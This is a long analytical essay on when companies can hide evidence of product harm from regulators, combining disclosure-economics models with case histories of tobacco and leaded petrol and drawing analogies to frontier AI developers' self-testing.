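# How industry structure helps or stops companies hiding harm from regulators, from tobacco to frontier AI

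## What concealment is and when it pays

Corporate concealment of harm means keeping evidence of a product's dangers from regulators. The best-known cases are cigarettes, leaded petrol and asbestos. Companies kept selling all three for decades after the first warnings, and for much of that time they mostly regulated themselves. Other industries gave up a dangerous product fairly quickly, or tried to hide a danger and failed. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the narrower question of when a seller will disclose bad news about a product, and their models partly explain why the outcomes differ so much.

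The same puzzle now arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They run most of the tests on their own models, some of which they never release. Whether their industry resembles tobacco or the industries that failed to hide harm depends a good deal on its structure: how concentrated the market is, how much profit a known harm would put at risk, who pays for the science, and how much more the companies know than the regulator.

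### Harm, self-regulation and the four features

External harm is damage that falls on people other than the seller and the buyer, or that the buyer cannot see. Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings* gives the example of asbestos in the United Kingdom, which was cheap because its price left out the cost of the damage. That cost fell on families, the health service, insurers and building owners.

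Under self-regulation, an industry sets, checks or enforces its own safety rules, and outsiders have little or no power to compel it. An AI company regulates itself when it alone decides which test results go into its model card, the document that describes a new model to the public.

Concealment is keeping evidence of harm from a regulator by not looking for it, not recording it, not sharing it or disputing it in bad faith. This is broader than lying, because a company can keep evidence from a regulator without saying anything false. When a company halts a study, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did with research on its own users, the regulator learns less even if the company never lies.

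Concentration is how few companies hold most of a market; the extreme case is a patented medicine with a single maker. Profit exposure is the share of a company's present and expected profit that it would lose if people knew about the harm and acted on it. Exposure was high for Manville, an American asbestos company that filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

Scientific dependence means that outsiders rely on the industry's money, data or laboratories to learn about the harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes this in AI, where the companies that would be regulated also do much of the research that regulators would use. Information asymmetry means that the company knows things about its product that the regulator does not know and cannot easily find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes frontier AI companies as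 having the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

Dependence and asymmetry often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A regulator with its own laboratory may still lack the company's complaint files. And a company could publish all its results, leaving no asymmetry, even though nobody had studied the questions it chose not to fund.

### Four things a company can do with evidence

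In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries as a guide to AI. They sort the relevant practices into four kinds, which correspond roughly to not looking, not sharing, disputing and not recording.

Information generation concerns which research is done and how. Le Menestrel and Rode recount that in the 1990s Bayer relied almost entirely on its own studies to argue against evidence that its insecticide Gaucho was toxic to bees. Information visibility concerns who sees the results, inside and outside the company. A firm controls visibility when, for example, it shows a toxicology report only to its lawyers.

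Perceived credibility is about how much people trust evidence once they have seen it. Brush Wellman produced beryllium, a metal whose dust causes lung disease. In the 1980s it hired public relations specialists for a campaign that claimed, among other things, that any report of disease below the exposure limit at the time was scientifically unsound. The last kind, acknowledgment, is about whether the company ever admits a risk, even internally. Tobacco industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing", according to *INDRA* (2026), which presents a search tool for the archives of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies.

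Distinguishing these practices matters for policy because a remedy for one can have no effect on another. For example, a law that compels companies to hand over their results does not require them to run tests.

### Why silence should fail

In the simplest economic model, concealment should fail. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the buyer knows that the seller knows, and the seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six. The buyer should always assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement,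 so the seller does best by giving the true number.

Economists call the process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with student grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. The students who are still silent then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades, and the process repeats down to the lowest grade.

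Grossman was mainly interested in monopoly. With many sellers the result is fairly obvious, because good sellers will want to set themselves apart. He showed that it also holds for a monopolist whose customers buy only once, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them. If his conditions hold, concentration makes no difference to disclosure, and a duty to disclose adds nothing to an ordinary ban on lying.

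Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* without assuming a particular market, and named a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one application. In the proof, a company can always get the judgment its product deserves by telling the truth, so it never settles for less. Because the regulator's judgments must also be right on average, and no product is judged worse than it deserves, none can be judged better than it deserves either.

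The argument's weak point, which Milgrom acknowledged, is its assumption that the regulator can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which the amount of data a seller holds varies at random and the buyer cannot verify it, but he did not develop the idea.

### Why silence works

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business itself. Smith sets out in full the model that grew out of this paper. In it, a company may or may not have a result, and a company without one cannot prove that it has none. A company that stays silent to hide bad news can therefore pass as one with nothing to report.

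A worked example makes the size of the effect visible. Let results run evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let the company hold a result with probability q. Suppose it speaks only when the result is at least some threshold t. A silent company then either has no result, which happens with probability 1 − q and implies an average true value of 0.5, or has hidden one, which happens with probability q × t and implies an average of t/2. The regulator's best guess, on hearing nothing, is the weighted average:

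[(1 − q) × 0.5 + (q × t) × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

A company whose result sits exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this guess has to equal t. Solving for t gives

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that the company holds a result (q) | It hides everything below (t) | Hidden results as a share of all cases | Share of silences that hide a result |
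|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a company with a very bad result of 0.05 is treated as a 0.41 if it keeps quiet. Honest companies with no result lose out, because their products are worth 0.5 on average but are also treated as 0.41.

As the regulator becomes more certain that a result exists, companies hide a smaller share of results, but the share shrinks slowly and always consists of the worst ones. At q = 0.99, when the regulator is nearly sure that a result exists, nine in ten silent companies are hiding one. The worst 9% of results still stay hidden, and those are the results a safety regulator most needs. Hiding stops only at q = 1, where Grossman's argument applies. This is a strong reason for a regulator to require a specified test by a specified date, because companies can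 then no longer excuse their silence by saying that no result exists.

Other frictions, such as a cost of disclosing, have a similar effect. If that cost is c on the same 0-to-1 scale, the threshold in the example becomes 2c even when everyone knows that a result exists, so a company with a cost of 0.1 hides the worst fifth of results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two ideas by assuming that only the company knows its cost. In its model, companies disclose more as the frictions fall. Where frictions are already low, more doubt about a company's cost leads to less disclosure, presumably because silence then has one more innocent explanation.

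Rivals are one source of such costs. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning that lets outsiders defend themselves. A competitor may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. A more advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it warns less often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but, over a wide range of cases, also makes each warning more likely to cause a rival to speed up. The result is theoretical, and Ding is clear that public records cannot establish whether any real warning changed a rival's plans. Still, it runs against Grossman's intuition that competition makes good sellers quick to disclose, because in this model competition gives laboratories a reason to keep quiet.

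Unravelling also requires an audience that knows harm is possible. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that a harmful effect is possible, and finds that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such customers grows. The problem is probably worse when the harm falls on people outside the transaction, since they may never have dealt with the company.

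The evidence from real markets is mixed. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites nutrition labels, where makers of healthier food disclose voluntarily and makers of worse food often do not. But Smith notes that managers issue bad news about earnings more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they wait. Both motives concern what happens after the day of the announcement, which the basic model leaves out.

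### The sum a company faces

Once silence can work, whether it pays is a matter of arithmetic. Hiding pays when

B > p × C / (1 + r)^T

where B is the profit that concealment protects, p is the chance of exposure, C is the extra cost that exposure brings (fines, damages, lost trust), r is the company's discount rate and T is the number of years until exposure. Le Menestrel and Rode make the same point in words. For a company that maximises profit, risks to health or the environment enter the calculation only so far as they threaten the business through liability, regulation or reputation.

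Delay sharply reduces the present value of a penalty. At a discount rate of 8%, a $1 billion penalty is worth about $215 million today if it arrives in 20 years, and $46 million if it arrives in 40. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the 20-year figure drops to about $107 million. Even if the company is certain to get caught, a product that earns $22 million a year for 20 years covers a billion-dollar penalty at the end of that period. DuPont faced a calculation of this kind over PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon.

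A company can therefore gain by prolonging an argument about the evidence, even if it never wins. At the same rate, delaying a $1 billion penalty due now by one more year is worth about $74 million. In the 1960s, for example, Monsanto defended PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, by arguing that it would take extensive research around the world to confirm or refute the early findings. Brush Wellman did something similar in the late 1990s, when it was already beyond doubt that the beryllium exposure limit failed to protect workers. The company began more research and convened a conference that called for further study before any new limit.

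An industry's features affect the terms of the inequality. High profit exposure raises B. Scientific dependence and information asymmetry lower p and lengthen T, because outsiders who rely on the company's data will take longer to find anything. The effect of concentration is less clear. A handful of companies can probably keep a common secret more easily than fifty, which would lower p, but a large company is also a bigger target for regulators and courts.

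The obvious remedy is to raise C, but this has limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and Le Menestrel and Rode point out that the prospect of insolvency weakens deterrence most when the harm is far in the future. Manville's bankruptcy, for example, came much too late to prompt precautions about asbestos.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Surprisingly, raising either the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often, apparently because the damages act as insurance for the buyer. Buyers who expect compensation for hidden bad news will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a different legal setting, a dispute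 between shareholders and managers, in which greater liability does encourage disclosure. The perverse effect depends on compensating buyers, so there is little reason to expect it from fines paid to the state or damages paid to injured neighbours.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator or the public about a risk, a test result or an incident. It is a natural remedy when companies hide results they already have, but it can also discourage them from testing, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A company that may keep quiet about bad results risks little by testing, because it can use good results to help sales and withhold the rest. If it must publish whatever it finds, bad results cost it money, so it will test less. Consumers could in principle be better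 off without the duty, because companies would learn more and would share at least the good results.

The strength of the effect depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell find the effect when companies aren't liable for harm and when they are liable only if negligent. It disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The company then bears the cost of the risk whether or not anyone knows about it, so it gains nothing by hiding the result, and the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome. This holds only if victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and in the long-running cases both conditions have often gone unmet.

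This is the strongest argument against relying on disclosure duties alone, but it hardly justifies leaving companies unregulated, because a regulator can require them to run tests as well as disclose the results. Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experimentation among their seven groups of policy options, alongside changes to liability, outside risk assessment and whistleblower protection.

### What an earlier comparison found

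Le Menestrel and Rode wrote the closest forerunner of a comparison by industry, a study for the European Environment Agency's series on late lessons from early warnings. They examined cases ranging from overfishing and benzene to growth hormones in meat, and asked why companies had not acted when the first signs of danger appeared. In virtually all of them, continuing looked profitable. Regulators often depended on information that the companies generated, and weak liability left most of the cost with society. Some agencies also had conflicting jobs. The US Department of Energy, for example, had to both produce nuclear weapons cheaply and protect workers from beryllium.

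Le Menestrel and Rode also found industries that pushed for precaution, though they regard such cases as a minority. Oyster farmers at Arcachon in France supported limits on TBT, a toxic paint for boat hulls, and beekeepers fought for recognition of the evidence against Gaucho. In both cases the harm fell on another industry, which had money at stake and a reason to investigate.

Their third finding is that people read ambiguous evidence in their own favour, often without noticing. This is hard to square with the inequality above, which assumes that somebody does the calculation. A former president of Manville blamed the asbestos disaster on denial by managers at every level, who were unwilling or unable to believe in the consequences. Such a company hides harm without deciding to. Yet in 1986, when Manville learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer, it labelled the product a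 possible carcinogen despite its lawyers' reluctance. It took nearly five years to establish that the excess of cancers was too small to justify the label, but Manville still benefited commercially from its candour.

The study's weakness is its selection of cases. Nearly all are warnings that went unheeded, and nearly all involve a profit motive. But companies that heed warnings want profits too, so the motive alone cannot explain which companies hide harm. Explaining that requires comparing industries that hid harm with industries that did not, and measuring how much profit was at stake in each.

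### The cases nobody found

Even a carefully balanced set of cases leaves out concealment that nobody exposed. Much of what historians know about tobacco comes from internal documents that litigation made public, and *INDRA* remarks that the makers of one such archive never meant it to be seen. An industry that hid its harm completely would have left no such archive, and outsiders could not distinguish it from an industry with nothing to hide.

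Exposed cases probably over-represent harms that doctors could trace to a product, companies that kept written records, and countries whose courts can compel the release of documents. This bias probably makes concealment look more likely to fail than it is. Some industries that seem to have been unable to hide harm may have hidden it better than those that were exposed. Comparing cases can therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how a feature such as scientific dependence worked, but very little about how often it leads to concealment.

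Economists can partly get round the problem by inferring hidden withholding from how often companies stay silent. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic, 2020) does this using Dye's model and results that follow a bell curve. With the evenly spread results of the worked example, companies stay silent in a share √(1 − q) of all cases, so if they are silent half the time, q must be 0.75, and half of those silences hide a bad result. The estimate depends on how accurate the model is, and Marinovic warns that the simple version needs amending because firms that disclosed last year are likely to disclose again. The method also requires a count of the occasions on which a company might have disclosed something. Investors have one for earnings forecasts, which are due on known dates, but a regulator in 1960 had no such count for a chemical company's private toxicology.

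## Tobacco: a few companies with one product and a shared research body

Lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of internal papers. Much of this material describes competitors acting together, from the first cancer scare in the early 1950s until the late 1990s.

### A shared research council

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes two publications that alarmed the companies. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. In December 1953 the heads of the main cigarette makers, advised by the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to counter the research with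 other research.

In January 1954 the companies published a newspaper advertisement called the "Frank Statement". Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies' closing argument in a later fraud case, lists its three pledges: to pay for research into tobacco and health, to appoint a board of disinterested scientists to advise on it, and to put a scientist of national repute in charge. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, opened that year under C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist. By the companies' count, it had spent over $300 million by 1999, on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists.

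Weatherall and colleagues call the same committee a propaganda machine. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a body can fund honest scientists and still publicise only the findings that suit its sponsors. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up favourable research and questioned the rest.

### Lawyers and the research companies avoided

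Outside scientists on the advisory board chose which ordinary grants to fund. From 1966 to 1990 the council also ran "Special Projects", which the board had no say in approving. The companies acknowledged in their brief that they paid for these projects to help with litigation and regulation. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) described how executives and lawyers directed joint research, partly through these projects and partly through the lawyers' numbered "special accounts". One attraction of putting lawyers in charge was that courts cannot normally demand confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. The government accused the companies of abusing this privilege to hide documents, which the companies denied.

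Lawyers also advised on ordinary grants. In 1978 the council's legal counsel advised against funding a study of nicotine's effect on the nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, a member of the advisory board, protested that the council should rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The council funded the study two months later. The companies cite the episode as proof that the board was independent, and the board did win this dispute. But the episode also shows that lawyers were screening research proposals, and a scientist less senior than Sommers might not have objected.

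The government also alleged that the companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to test their cigarettes on live animals in their own laboratories, and to share with each other any way they found to make a safer cigarette. The companies admitted to some version of the sharing agreement and said they had told the US health secretary about it in 1968. They denied that the agreement on animal testing existed, pointing to biological research that companies had done in-house and through contractors, but conceded that some employees may have believed in such an agreement.

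If both parts existed, they supported each other. The main commercial reason to test cigarettes on animals was the chance of finding a safer one and taking customers from rivals. A company that had to share its discovery would gain much less from testing, and would still risk producing evidence that plaintiffs could use against it in court.

### Why nobody broke ranks

In Grossman's model, sellers end up disclosing the quality of their products because any seller with a better product gains by saying so. No cigarette company had a product safe enough to gain this way. A company that admitted smoking caused cancer would have implicated its own brands as well as its competitors', and in the 1950s these companies sold little besides cigarettes.

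The threat of lawsuits strengthened the companies' common interest. An admission by one company would have helped smokers suing any of the others, and would have done the most damage to the company that made it. With only about six companies, each could watch the others.

The companies came closest to breaking ranks in the "tar derby" of the 1950s, when they competed to advertise lower tar. In their brief, the companies cite this as proof that they never agreed to avoid competing on health. It is fair evidence against a complete truce, but a company could advertise less tar without admitting that tar caused disease, so the industry could keep denying the harm in public. The companies also blamed the lack of explicit health claims on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which required proof of such claims. If they were right, a rule against false advertising also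 discouraged the kind of comparison that might have begun to undermine that denial.

The companies also had a common interest in weak regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that the first federal rule, in 1966, required each packet to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this rather than a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones.

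### What industry ties predicted

By the 1980s the argument had moved to passive smoking, which harms people who have not chosen to smoke, such as smokers' children and bar staff. This gave governments a stronger reason to intervene. Reviews of the evidence disagreed about whether there was any harm, and Barnes and Bero (1998) investigated why in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*.

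Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the two researchers then classified its conclusion. Reviewers counted as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

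Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. After controlling for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher for affiliated authors. The 95% confidence interval is very wide (16 to 477), but even its lower end is a large effect.

At most 77 of the reviews had unaffiliated authors, and ten of those found no harm, a rate of at least 13%. Multiplying the corresponding odds by the odds ratio of 88 gives a rate of roughly 93% for affiliated authors, so they were well under 88 times as likely to find no harm. No other factor in the analysis predicted the conclusion, so a regulator could not have screened out the industry's reviews by picking the better-written or peer-reviewed ones.

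The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, so none of this proves that money changed anyone's mind. At trial, the companies stressed that the government had not found any outside scientist who wrote something insincere on their behalf. That may well be true, but a legislator who relied on the 39 reviews would still have been misled.

### How true results can mislead

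Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much a propagandist can mislead people without fraud. In the model, scientists compare two actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether its rate is 55% or 45%. In the tobacco case, B could stand for discouraging smoking.

The model runs in rounds:

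1. Each scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times and shares the result with colleagues.
2. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of B and do no research, hear the results of some of the scientists.
3. The propagandist looks at every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers only those in which B failed more often than it worked.
4. Scientists and policymakers revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

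An example shows why this is effective. Suppose that 20 scientists each try B ten times a round. By chance, about 26% of such small studies will make B look worse than A, so the propagandist has about five to pass on. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies a policymaker's odds on B by 11/9, and each failure divides them by 11/9. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears, on average, about ten more successes than failures. The propagandist's five studies contain about 16 more failures than successes. Overall, the policymaker hears about six more failures than successes, which cuts the odds on B by about two-thirds every round.

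| Policymaker's belief that B is better | Without propagandist | With propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% |
| After one typical round | 71% | 9% |
| After two | 95% | 3% |
| After three | 99% | 1% |

In this example, a policymaker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 scientists before the evidence supported the right conclusion on average. This is partly because the propagandist repeats some studies the policymaker has already heard about, so they are counted twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the repeats, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained. In the example, ignoring repeats reduces the number of scientists needed from 16 to nine.

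Larger studies are a better defence. If each scientist tries B 100 times rather than ten, only about 13% of studies mislead, and listening to two scientists is enough. Adding more scientists can make matters worse, because a policymaker who still has time for only ten of them hears no more good evidence than before, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The best tactic is to make each study as small as possible. If the propagandist splits 1,000 trials into 1,000 studies of one trial each, B will fail in about 450 of them, and the propagandist can publish those. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B. But sharing other people's results is often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. A company can also fund good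 research on a different danger. The tobacco companies' council supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work on asbestos and lung cancer was useful to them because it pointed to another cause of the disease.

The model's main weakness is that its policymakers naively take the studies they are shown at face value. Grossman's buyer would wonder why a cigarette company never shared an unfavorable study, and would discount the ones it did share. Real audiences probably fall between the two. An expert witness for the companies testified that the public had universally disbelieved their statements about smoking and disease. If so, the model overstates the effect on smokers, though a legislator looking for a reason to wait needed only to see that scientists seemed to disagree. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone cannot establish what happened with tobacco.

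### How the silence broke

In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of internal documents from Brown and Williamson, one of the larger companies. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had copied them. Researchers published the first studies of such documents in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits that research with persuading health campaigners to stop treating the companies as partners. One document, a 1989 plan written for a British tobacco company, showed that the companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. They promoted the codes anyway to prevent binding rules and gain access to ministers.

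Also in 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the companies for the cost of treating smokers' illnesses. Until then, most plaintiffs had been individual smokers, whom the companies could outspend and blame for choosing to smoke. A state had more money for litigation and could not be blamed for smokers' choices.

Liggett was the first company to settle, reaching terms with five states in 1996. It was the smallest of the major tobacco companies, with about 2% of the market. In a wider deal the next year, it agreed to acknowledge that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and to hand over documents, including records of its dealings with the other companies' lawyers.

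Liggett's size helps to explain why it moved first. Its share of sales was so small that it gained little from protecting the industry's profits, yet a single large verdict could have bankrupted it. It had little money to offer the states but could give them evidence. Liggett's owner was also fighting for control of a larger rival at the time, and an equally small company without that motive might have stayed loyal to the industry.

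Courts then compelled the rest of the industry to produce its files. In 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. The California report puts the payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes.

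The payments were large, but they came 44 years after the Frank Statement. Discounted at 8% a year, they were worth only about $3 billion in 1954, assuming the companies paid in equal instalments.

The federal government sued separately in 1999, under a racketeering law that Congress wrote for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government alleged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), in the same case, puts her factual findings at over 4,000. An appeals court upheld the verdict and nearly all the remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

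The penalties were mild by comparison. The government had at one point asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, but later cut its overall demand to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler did not order the programme, but she banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and told the companies to publish corrections and give the court detailed marketing data. Appeals delayed the corrections until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

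Litigation is therefore a powerful but slow way to obtain documents, and it works only if the documents survive. The U.S. Department of Justice records that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers broke a court order to preserve evidence. The court fined the company $2.75 million and barred the eleven from testifying. Philip Morris said the employees had deleted emails inadvertently.

### The companies' defence

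The companies argued that they had kept the promises of the Frank Statement. Their grants led to at least 6,400 scientific publications, some of which linked smoking to disease, and federal health reports cited the research hundreds of times. One contractor funded by the council published a finding that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in the lungs of mice. This is good evidence that the grant programme was not a sham. It is much weaker evidence against the charge of selective sharing, because in the model selective sharing occurs even though every scientist is honest.

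The companies also argued that they had taken part in a real scientific debate. The government's historian conceded at trial that there had been a controversy before 1964, when the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, issued a report that blamed smoking for lung cancer. As late as 1961, the official in charge of cancer control at the Public Health Service had said there was "no proof". Kessler largely agreed with the companies on this point, finding that no consensus existed until 1964. But she also found that they had recognised the growing evidence internally while denying it in public.

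The companies' defence is weaker for the years after 1964. They said that they and some independent scientists still wanted proof of how smoke causes cancer, rather than statistics showing that smokers get it more often. They also argued that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud. That is true of sincere disagreement, but an internal Brown and Williamson document contained the phrase "Doubt is our product". The companies replied that the document also contained the phrase "Truth is our message" and advice to staff to stick to well-documented facts. Even on that reading, the plan was to choose the facts that would keep the controversy going.

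### Whether concentration was the cause

The timing suggests that market concentration alone did not cause the concealment. A few companies had dominated the American cigarette market for decades before 1953, but they set up a joint research body only when evidence linking smoking to cancer threatened their sales and put more of their profit at risk.

The sugar industry had a joint research body before the cigarette companies did, even though it had many more producers. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported its position. In 1954 the cigarette companies' committee hired the foundation's first scientific director.

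Industry money can skew the evidence without a joint body. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis, made long after the council had closed, of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Potential harm was found in 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts of interest, but in only 7.7% of those funded by tobacco companies. The 7.7% probably rests on very few studies, since one in thirteen would produce it.

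Industry concentration probably mattered most for the research that companies agreed not to do. Any trade association can fund grants, but a ban on animal testing fails as soon as one member takes the risk of looking for a safer cigarette. Six companies could enforce such a ban among themselves. German carmakers, also few in number, later reached their own understanding about cleaning exhaust gases.

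Acting together also made the companies vulnerable to one another. They had shared lawyers, committees and research, so each held evidence against the others, and even a company with 2% of the market could expose the rest.

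## Leaded petrol and medicines: who pays for the science and who sees it

Cigarette companies never had a monopoly on research into smoking, because doctors with no ties to them kept publishing. The makers of leaded petrol came much closer to one, because for about four decades a laboratory they paid for produced nearly all the research on whether lead in petrol harmed the public. Drug companies also pay for most trials of their own products, but they find it much harder to hide a bad result from the regulator.

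### The additive and the contract

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. Other additives worked, including ethyl alcohol, but lead was cheap. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated in 1923 that the lead additive could earn about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now Exxon) set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of General Motors, was one of the manufacturers.

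*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how the government came to depend on these companies for evidence. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would probably linger in busy streets. Officials considered running their own experiments, but the head of the responsible division objected that these might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General asked about safety, Midgley replied that the companies had given it serious thought but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

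General Motors expected people to distrust a study it ran itself, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to run one. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the letters leaked. But in July 1924 a research director at General Motors told the American Medical Association that the study would find no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

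### Deaths at Bayway and the 1925 conference

In the last week of October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers in the unit that made the additive became severely ill. By Kovarik's count, seven workers had already died at General Motors and DuPont plants over the previous year or so, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. The editor of a local newspaper near DuPont's plant said the company suppressed news about it. The Bayway poisonings were harder to keep quiet because the refinery was close to New York, the victims were hallucinating and violent, and a medical examiner called the district attorney.

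The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its finding that the danger to the public was remote. Critics, notably Harvard's Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought together more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. Much of their disagreement was about the burden of proof. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought nobody should put such a substance into general use until it was proved harmless. Most public health officials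 there wanted firm evidence of harm before any ban.

The companies also told the conference that nothing else would work, although they discussed alternatives in their own memos and Sun Oil was already selling petrol blended with alcohol. According to a newspaper report that Kovarik quotes, the organisers had planned to hear from people with substitutes but dropped them at the last minute. Grossman's model depends on sellers of better products speaking up, and these sellers lost their best chance to do so in front of the regulator.

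Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of academic experts investigated. The committee compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with 57 who did not, and with 61 men from dusty lead plants. It relied on a test by Ethyl to estimate exposure in the street, and in that test 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine stores lead only when it is fairly new, so the test greatly understated how much lead comes out of the exhaust.

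After seven months the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause slow and less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Nobody acted on this. Robert Kehoe, who ran Ethyl's studies, argued that because there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for the research.

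### Kehoe's rule and "normal" lead

Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and head of the Kettering Laboratory. He taught that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. In his experiments, people ate or breathed measured doses for months or years. He concluded that symptoms appeared at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. Doctors used the adult figure until 1980. The Surgeon General lowered the children's figure to 40 in 1972, and by the early 1990s it was 10.

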